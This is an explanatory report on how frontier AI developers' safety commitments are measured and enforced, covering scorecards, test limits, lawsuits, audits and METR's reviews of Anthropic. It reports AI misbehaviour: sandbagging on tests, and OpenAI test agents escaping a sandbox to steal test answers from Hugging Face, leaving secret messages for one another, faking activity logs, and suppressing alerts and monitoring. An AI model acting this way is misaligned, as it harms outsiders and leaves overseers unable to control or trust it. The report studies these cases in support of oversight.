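*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports that early company frameworks promised tests designed to reveal a model's full capabilities. A test can prove that a model is able to do something, but if the model fails, the test shows only that it didn't succeed with the instructions, tools and time it was given. When the White House announced its list of commitments, a researcher at CNAS (2023), an American think tank, observed that there was no straightforward way to identify the full extent of a model's dangerous capabilities.

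A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can read the reasoning it writes, examine its internal activity and train it to try harder. These methods may expose sandbagging, but they cannot rule it out. Written reasoning can also mislead, as it did in Google's training run with the accidental penalty.

The EU code deals with this by requiring effort as well as results. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to minimise the risks of sandbagging and of underestimating a model's capabilities. An auditor with inside access can compare a company's methods with those in recent research and could prove that it skipped an obvious one. The auditor still can't verify the result, but a court could enforce the duty to look properly.

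### What sixteen companies could show

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how well companies had kept their White House commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators. A company scored one if its documents showed that it had met the indicator, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments was a major source of disagreement.

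The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
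| Helping to solve society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

The score for marking content is too high because companies that made no image or audio models automatically got full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent.

The paper counts eleven of the 16 companies as scoring zero on weight security, but its detailed scores give one of them, Palantir, full marks. Using the detailed scores would leave ten zeros and raise the average to 23 percent, still the lowest in the table.

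The 64 percent for public reporting also covers indicators with very different results. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps sell the models, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. A reader can easily see that a report exists, but the report may leave out the safety evaluations.

### What a zero means

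These scores cannot show that companies kept their visible promises and neglected the hidden ones, because the study counted published evidence, and good security produces little of that. Public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments that required companies to publish anything. A company that protected its weights perfectly but said nothing about it could have scored zero on weight security without breaking its promise.

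Some of the zeros reflect how narrow the question was. Amazon got no point for detecting insider threats because the researchers found no evidence specific to its Nova models. Anthropic described its access-management tools but missed a point because it didn't specifically say it restricted access to the weights. Some signatories largely did not develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

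The points that companies did earn have the same weakness. Anthropic received one because its policy indicated that it had a programme against insider threats, but nobody checked whether the programme would catch insiders.

A score of zero is stronger evidence that a company broke a promise if companies that keep it usually publish proof. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all companies protect their weights well, and that 30 percent of those publish proof while none of the others do. A company that publishes no proof still has a 41 percent chance of having good security. Now suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all companies offer rewards for reporting flaws, and that 95 percent of those advertise them while none of the others do. A company that advertises no rewards has only about a 5 percent chance of offering them. The low score for rewards is therefore more worrying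 than the even lower score for weight security, since companies that offer rewards need to advertise them to attract many reports.

Companies also have good reasons to keep some security details secret. A thief could use a list of staff with access to the weights to choose whom to bribe, and a description of the alarms to avoid them. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies should still share the details with trusted parties, such as their home governments.

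This doesn't justify complete silence. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each weight-security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. A company could, for example, name the outside firm that tested its defences and say what kind of attacker the firm imitated, without revealing the weaknesses it found. Readers would then rely on the testing firm's competence and independence, but they would have more than the company's own word.

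### What changed by 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026, with evidence up to June 3. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, public documents and a survey that five companies answered. Anthropic again came first, with a C+. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and Google DeepMind stayed at C. Meta rose from D to D+, Z.ai fell from D to D−, and xAI and DeepSeek both fell from D to F. Alibaba Cloud stayed at D−, and Mistral entered the index with an F.

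Small changes in these grades don't mean much. After the previous edition in late 2025, the institute added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, and a new expert joined the panel. Reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, which measures a policy position more than a safety practice. The grades also can't be compared directly with the percentages in the White House study, because the grades reflect reviewers' judgments of quality, while the percentages are based on counting evidence of specific actions.

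As American and European legal deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks. But the first four also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. Some made pausing depend on what competitors did.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. That fairly describes the promises to pause, but companies were also publishing more of the documents that an outsider can check, even as they gave themselves more discretion over decisions made out of public view. Legal duties may explain the increase in publication, and competition is a likely cause of the added discretion. Nothing in the index suggests that writing longer frameworks made companies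 less willing to pause, so it is not evidence of crowding out.

Outsiders noticed the weaker promises only because the companies had published the earlier ones. But Stelling and colleagues found that companies sometimes changed their frameworks without clearly explaining why, which makes it hard to tell a sensible correction from a retreat. The EU code requires every update to include a log of what changed and why.

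The newer scorecard still relies on what companies disclose. The institute says it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A low grade may therefore reflect bad practice or just poor disclosure, and a company that published false claims could get a better grade than it deserved.

### One promise, checked four ways

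Suppose a developer says, "We test for dangerous capabilities before release." On launch day it publishes a system card reporting that its new model completed 6 of 40 hacking tasks. (The figures in this example are invented.)

A reader can confirm that the card appeared on time and includes results from hacking tests. If the developer had promised to publish those results and the card left them out, a saved copy would prove the breach. But the card is the developer's own account, so it isn't independent evidence that anyone ran the tests or ran them on the version of the model that went on sale.

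A customer can go further by giving the released model similar tasks. If it completes 18 of 40, the developer may have tested it badly. But the customer may have used better tools, or the developer may have improved the model since launch. If the model completes only two, it may be refusing tasks that the testers' version attempted. Customers don't normally get the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the EU code, developers should give testers that version, where appropriate, because refusals can hide what a model can do.

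An auditor with the company's logs can find out how the tests were run. The code requires the report to the AI Office to include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, with more on request. Suppose the auditor finds in the logs that the team spent three days on the tests, used a version from a month before launch and let the model try each task only once. The auditor can then prove all of this and confirm that the developer tested before release.

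An auditor would find it harder to judge whether the testing was adequate. If a model succeeds at a task in 2 percent of attempts, a single attempt will miss that ability 98 percent of the time, while an attacker who can try 200 times has about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once. One attempt is clearly too few, but the auditor would struggle to say whether 50 or 500 would be enough, because that depends on how persistent real attackers are and how much damage a success would do. Under the code, testers should match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. That gives the auditor a better question to ask, but answering it still takes judgement.

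Suppose a stronger team takes the full 20 business days and lets the model try each task 500 times, and the model still solves 6 out of 40. Somebody may find a better way to prompt the model next month and raise the result to 20. The model may also have performed below its ability because it detected the tests. Neither possibility would mean that the developer had broken its promise to test, and no amount of access could have ruled both out on the day of release.

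A regulator can verify that a developer published its tests and, with access to the logs, that it ran them as described, but nobody can verify in the same way that the tests would have caught every danger. Regulators can replace part of the vague duty to test adequately with requirements that are easier to check, such as the number of days of testing, the version of the model and the evaluator's financial independence. But a company can meet all of these requirements with 20 days of easy questions, so someone who understands the dangers still has to review them.

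## What has been enforced against AI developers?

Frontier developers' safety promises have been legally binding in California only since January 2026, so the enforcement record is short. Some of it concerns harm that victims, or anyone online, could see, and the rest concerns safety rules that a developer may have broken out of public view. If visibility decides what gets enforced, officials should have acted sooner on visible harm, needed less evidence from the companies and got firmer results.

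### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X could give Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI, a photograph of a real person and have it remove the clothes. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at no fewer than 23,000.

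Officials in three places acted within weeks. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12, 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Grok images the same week, and on January 16 he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop at once and report its corrective steps within five days. On January 26, the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

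None of them needed xAI's records to start. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites news reports and an outside analysis of 20,000 images that Grok made between Christmas and New Year. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and some of those people appeared to be children. California law prohibits making and distributing sexual images of children, so the images themselves were evidence of a crime.

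More than ten months later, none of the three cases seems to have led to a penalty. Bonta has apparently announced no fine, suit or settlement over the images. The Commission's case was still undecided on December 3, when Vergnolle wrote about it. Ofcom has not even issued a provisional finding, which would set out its case and let X respond.

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulators' decisions, records that Ofcom decided on February 3 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. The case therefore concerns the platform that spread the images, not the company that built the model. Later that month Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts and devices to see what an ordinary user would see, which a regulator can do without the company's permission.

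Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that under certain conditions, accounts that had not proved their owner's age could still open pornography that X had restricted to adults. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. In October, Ofcom then set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had breached them, to concentrate on illegal content. The fault X had fixed was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation.

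The cases are slow partly because the harm is much easier to see than the breach. Ofcom must decide whether X carried out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk of illegal content and took proportionate measures against it. Millions of images suggest that it did not, but to prove it, Ofcom needs to know what X's staff considered and what they could reasonably have done. X holds that evidence, and the standard is as open to argument as "good engineering practices" was at the Ohio refinery.

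The European case has a similar difficulty, although some of the evidence is public. X has published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. To show that X should have included it, she had to study how the chatbot and the platform fit together legally and technically. She concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so the reports should have covered it.

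X did assess the risk of child sexual abuse images in general and classed their spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites press reports of internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Nobody could have learned the team's size from the images, but it may matter more than they do for judging what X and xAI should have done.

The Commission can take years to penalize even conduct that every user can see. In late 2025, after a two-year investigation, it fined X €120 million, partly because the blue checkmarks on accounts could expose users to scams. This was its first penalty under the EU's rules on online content. X has asked an EU court to annul the fine, and the US Justice Department is supporting the challenge, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

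A case against Meta is moving no faster. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated December 3, accuses the company of failing to assess and limit the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Users had seen these advertisements billions of times. The finding, which is still preliminary, came more than two and a half years after the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024. At the same pace, the Commission would reach a preliminary finding on Grok in the late summer of 2028.

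### The EU's ban on nudification apps

European lawmakers finished a new rule before the Commission had decided the Grok case under the old one. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

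The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the report does show that the sites are easy to find. If most are still online in a year, the authorities will not be able to blame a lack of evidence that the sites exist, though they might still have trouble identifying the operators or reaching them abroad.

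The ban is harder to apply to a general image generator than to a website that advertises undressing people, because the website's purpose is plain. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, a company may sell a general image generator in the EU only with "adequate technical safeguards" against such images. Suppose a model refuses 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts to undress someone. If users make a million attempts, it will produce about 100 illegal images. Each one is visible, but a regulator still has to decide whether a filter that fails once in 10,000 attempts is adequate.

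Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule as much as vigorous enforcement of the existing ones. The ban removes one problem in the Grok case, because it applies to the AI system and not only to the platform that spreads its images, but somebody still has to judge the safeguards.

### State suits over chatbots

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The state's attorney general called it the first such suit by any state, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The attorney general accused OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT while hiding serious risks and ignoring warnings from inside and outside the company. Action News Jax reported that the complaint refers to two shootings.

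The suit has ten counts, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that maximum, a hundred violations would cost OpenAI $1 million, the same as the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so the state has many opportunities to find a hundred violations.

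Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT by mid-November. The states allege that the chatbot has harmed children, given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the chatbot.

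Harmful conversations are visible violations because the user or a grieving family may have a copy, but they don't prove what the company knew. The Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", which means the state thinks it is true but cannot yet vouch for it. Those allegations include the claim that OpenAI suppressed internal warnings. An alleged hidden failure has therefore come before a court as part of a case about visible harm, and the state will have to prove it with documents it may not have seen.

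### Two complaints about OpenAI's own rules

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex that did not involve any injury. Altman had said the model was OpenAI's first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The group said the framework required protections at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or concealing its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put those protections in place.

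OpenAI called the wording of its rule ambiguous and argued that a model needed the protections only if it could also work alone for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company had stated this interpretation in the model's system card, the same document in which it reported following the rule. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

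Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading of the wording, that might not settle the case, but the state would then have to show that the model could work alone for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from substitute tests and its own experts' judgement that the model could not, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. A regulator will have a hard time proving that a developer broke its duty if the duty depends on an ability that even the developer can't measure.

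The group's September complaint is much simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. The company committed to assessing each new model for cyber offence, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, and to assigning a risk tier from one to three in each category. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the next three major releases (the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September) contained no tiers.

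Each of the three releases lacks a tier for all four categories, which makes 12 missing tiers, and anyone can confirm this by searching three public documents. In February, by contrast, the Midas Project had to argue about what the framework meant, what the model could do and which safeguards OpenAI was running internally.

The tiers may be missing because OpenAI made the assessments but kept the results to itself. In that case, it seems to have left them out of a summary that SB 53 requires. If it assigned no tiers, it seems to have departed from a framework that the law obliges it to follow.

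OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched the regulations. It published assessments under the older framework and rated Astra at the top level for cyber risk. A court might accept that these assessments fulfilled the substance of what OpenAI promised. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. That gap is the hardest for OpenAI to explain, because SB 53 specifically covers catastrophic harm from a model that escapes its developer's control.

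No SB 53 penalty appears to have followed either complaint. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so one may be under way. If the state proved one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. In early December, the September complaint was less than three months old, too soon to conclude that officials had ignored it, but the February complaint had been public for ten months.

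Outsiders will also have trouble learning whether companies are obeying the rest of the law. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot use records requests to obtain the incident reports developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection, told a hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

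### The intrusion at Hugging Face

That hearing was about a July 2026 incident that had made the hidden side of AI safety front-page news. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a sealed computing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had shut the attack down days before OpenAI connected it to its testing. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face, the victim, told it about the attack.

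OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the intrusion to the state. SB 53 covers four kinds of incident, and only one, a model deceiving its developer, can count without death, injury or catastrophic harm. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether the intrusion qualified as that kind of incident.

They thought the incident arguably met the law's requirement that it happen outside a test designed to provoke deception, because OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. They were less sure that the agents had deceived anyone, since public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The hardest condition to meet seemed to be that the incident show a materially higher catastrophic risk, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

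Their underlying objection is that a company has to report an incident only if it already knows that the incident involved deception and increased the risk of catastrophe. Officials want the reports to help them find that out. The law also requires little more in a report than a date and a short summary.

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, published the results of an outside investigation. Mission Local reported that their findings included agents leaving secret messages for one another and faking parts of their own activity logs. Faked logs look much like deception to get around monitoring, so the case for a duty to report was stronger by the end of August than when Snow spoke. The state would still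 have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the office did not publicly change its position. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion if Governor Newsom had signed it. He said so while running for Congress and had an obvious interest in being proved right. Nobody can test his claim, but SB 1047 would at least have required outside audits. The investigators who examined the incident had access because OpenAI allowed it. They could review only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

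### From subpoena to lawsuit

Other officials acted despite the missing duty to report. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states were demanding answers. By September, California Attorney General Bonta had opened a formal investigation. At the end of that month he served a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, and announced it in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

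California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company misled the public by claiming that it kept such tests under strict control. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

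The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. A public nuisance is, roughly, an activity that endangers or obstructs the community. Under that law, the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI broke a particular line of its safety framework, and a judge can order changes that may cost the company far more than a $1 million penalty. These advantages probably influenced the choice of laws, though Bonta's office has not said so. The state could still use SB 53, because California's unfair competition law lets it treat a breach of another statute as an unfair practice.

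Much of the state's evidence came from OpenAI. Bonta relied on the company's October report that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and on its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI also admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The state says it does not know the full extent of the problem. It accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knew about. Bonta called this stonewalling. A company may have legitimate reasons to withhold some records, and the public has seen only one side of the dispute.

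OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He also said the company took the problem seriously and would keep working with the attorney general.

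The complaint that OpenAI has been singled out has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed agents that gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and California does not appear to have sued either company. But other companies' failures would not make OpenAI's testing safe, and an enforcer has to start with some company. The state's harder task will be to show which safeguards OpenAI should have had, because "necessary" and "adequate" can be interpreted in many ways.

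### How the cases compare

The table counts the Grok cases from Christmas 2025, when the images in California's analysis begin, and the Hugging Face case from July 16, 2026.

| Case | First formal step | Time taken | Evidence at the start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images, Britain | Investigation | 18 days | Press reports of the images | Open, no provisional finding |
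| Grok images, California | Investigation, then letter to xAI | About 20 days, then 22 days to the letter | Press reports and an outside count | No known penalty |
| Grok images, EU | Investigation | 32 days | Images on X | Undecided |
| ChatGPT, Florida | Lawsuit | No single starting event | Public statements, with other allegations on belief | Pending |
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | None known | – | Framework and system card | No known penalty |
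| Missing risk tiers | None known | – | Framework and three system cards | No known penalty |
| Hugging Face intrusion, California | Investigation, then lawsuit | About two months, then four months to the lawsuit | The victim's report and OpenAI's disclosures | Pending |

Officials responded faster to the images, in weeks rather than months, using evidence anyone could collect, but the results are no firmer. No official in the table has won a final ruling or a fine, and California's case about hidden testing had reached a court within four months, while its case about Grok apparently had not. Lawsuits and investigations are not equivalent, however, because an American attorney general can file a suit based partly on belief, whereas Ofcom and the Commission have to gather their evidence and hear from the company before they rule.

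The two OpenAI cases in California make a more useful comparison, because the same attorney general could have acted on both. The missing risk tiers are easier to prove than bad containment, but he has taken no known action over them. He sued over containment, where the evidence was much weaker but another company had suffered an attack. Harm to an outsider seems to have mattered more than ease of proof.

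The 80 other losses of control fit this pattern, since officials began a formal investigation only after an incident whose victim could detect it and speak publicly. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but outsiders did not know about it, and no subpoena followed until September. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's own network instead of reaching Hugging Face, California might still know nothing about the other incidents. However, the intrusion may also have been the most serious incident, which could help explain the response.

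Hidden failures can therefore lead to a serious case, at least once they have hurt someone outside the company. The Hugging Face suit resembles the data-breach fines against Meta and British Airways, which regulators imposed for poor security after attackers had exposed it. We can infer little from the suit about what happens to a developer whose containment is just as weak but whose agents have not yet escaped.

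The suit could also discourage other developers from disclosing failures. OpenAI's disclosures helped California sue it, while a company that had lost control of its agents and said nothing would have given the state less evidence. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that do not. At that time, according to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures. The others may have had none or may not have disclosed them. Requiring every developer to report such incidents would reduce the disadvantage of disclosing them, but only if officials could catch those that failed to report.

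### The EU AI Office's first months

The European cases over Grok and scam advertisements concern platforms. Model developers are overseen by the EU's AI Office, whose enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The office does not appear to have announced a fine or a formal case against a developer since then. It could be requesting information from companies privately, and four months would be very quick for a European case, since the one over X's checkmarks took two years.

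The office should eventually know more about hidden failures than California does, because developers that signed the EU code must send the office their full frameworks and report serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement. American officials might therefore learn from the EU about a failure at an American company.

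The AI Office also has easy cases it could start with. The research group AIAL has already published a list of models that appear to lack the required summary of their training data, and the office could pursue these without inspecting any testing environments. A few fines would be reasonable, since developers have to publish the summaries. But if the office issued 20 such fines and asked no questions about containment, its record would begin to resemble the SEC's from the years when that agency focused on late filings.

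## Can audits, insiders and liability make hidden failures provable?

Regulators need evidence from inside an AI developer to ask it useful questions about containment. An auditor can collect that evidence, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who then has a reason to find nothing wrong. Economists tested a remedy on industrial plants in Gujarat, India.

### An experiment on auditors

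Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study hired a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimneys, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

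Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit. Taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

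The regulator agreed to try new rules on about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random. Four things changed for these plants:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings
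- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants still using the old system to check the auditors' readings. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. Auditors had reported 73 percent just under the limit, where a reading would pass without looking suspiciously low, but the engineers found only 19 percent there.

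Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this share by about 80 percent. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better incentives had made the same firms more honest.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how much readings normally vary), mostly at the plants with the highest readings. These plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large breaches. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. Honest audits might have achieved much less under a regulator that never acted on them.

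The researchers tested all four changes together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers estimated that honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than making up the numbers, but the average payment rose by only 21,000. An auditor would still have made more money by inventing readings, unless the engineers caught him.

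### More inspections

A regulator could also send its own inspectors more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested this in Gujarat by doubling the inspection rate at some plants and choosing the extra visits at random. They report that compliance rose only slightly. They suspect that the extra visits went to the wrong plants, because random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose itself.

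Inspectors using their own judgement visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit the plants they expected to pollute most ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. The regulator still had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

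There are few enough frontier AI developers that a regulator could visit them all. Choosing what to examine inside each company is harder, because a developer may run thousands of tests. Random re-checks would help. Suppose an auditor reports 200 test results, ten of them invented, and a second team reruns 40 of the tests, chosen at random. The second team has about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one test whose result was invented. Each rerun would have to use the same version of the model and the same tools, so the developer would need to keep both.

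Re-checks work well in Gujarat because two honest engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. They would also work for an AI developer's network settings, access controls and test logs, but would help much less in determining whether a model has dangerous aims, because there is no agreed way to measure this.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of July 15. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low. The rating was up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

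The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's risk report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

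Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Reassurance based on limited capability weakens as models become more capable.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

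The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for the omission, but it gave the public too favourable a picture. Jurkovic and colleagues could correct this only because Anthropic had shown them the examples.

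Anthropic has since given METR much more access. It announced on October 15 that six METR staff were getting almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. The company cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

Anthropic can still redact confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the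 redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from automated R&D had been low in July. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It was therefore willing to disagree publicly with a company that had given it access.

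Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, thinks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" developers' safety claims, because most are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Otherwise a company could hire a friendly evaluator undetected. The redactions at Anthropic show how hard it is to publish such evidence. One compromise would be to give a regulator the full evidence and publish a redacted version.

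This kind of review can uncover failures that leave traces inside a company, such as weak monitoring or skipped tests. It requires scarce experts whom the company trusts with its secrets. It could also become a formality if reviewers read only a report the company wrote for them.

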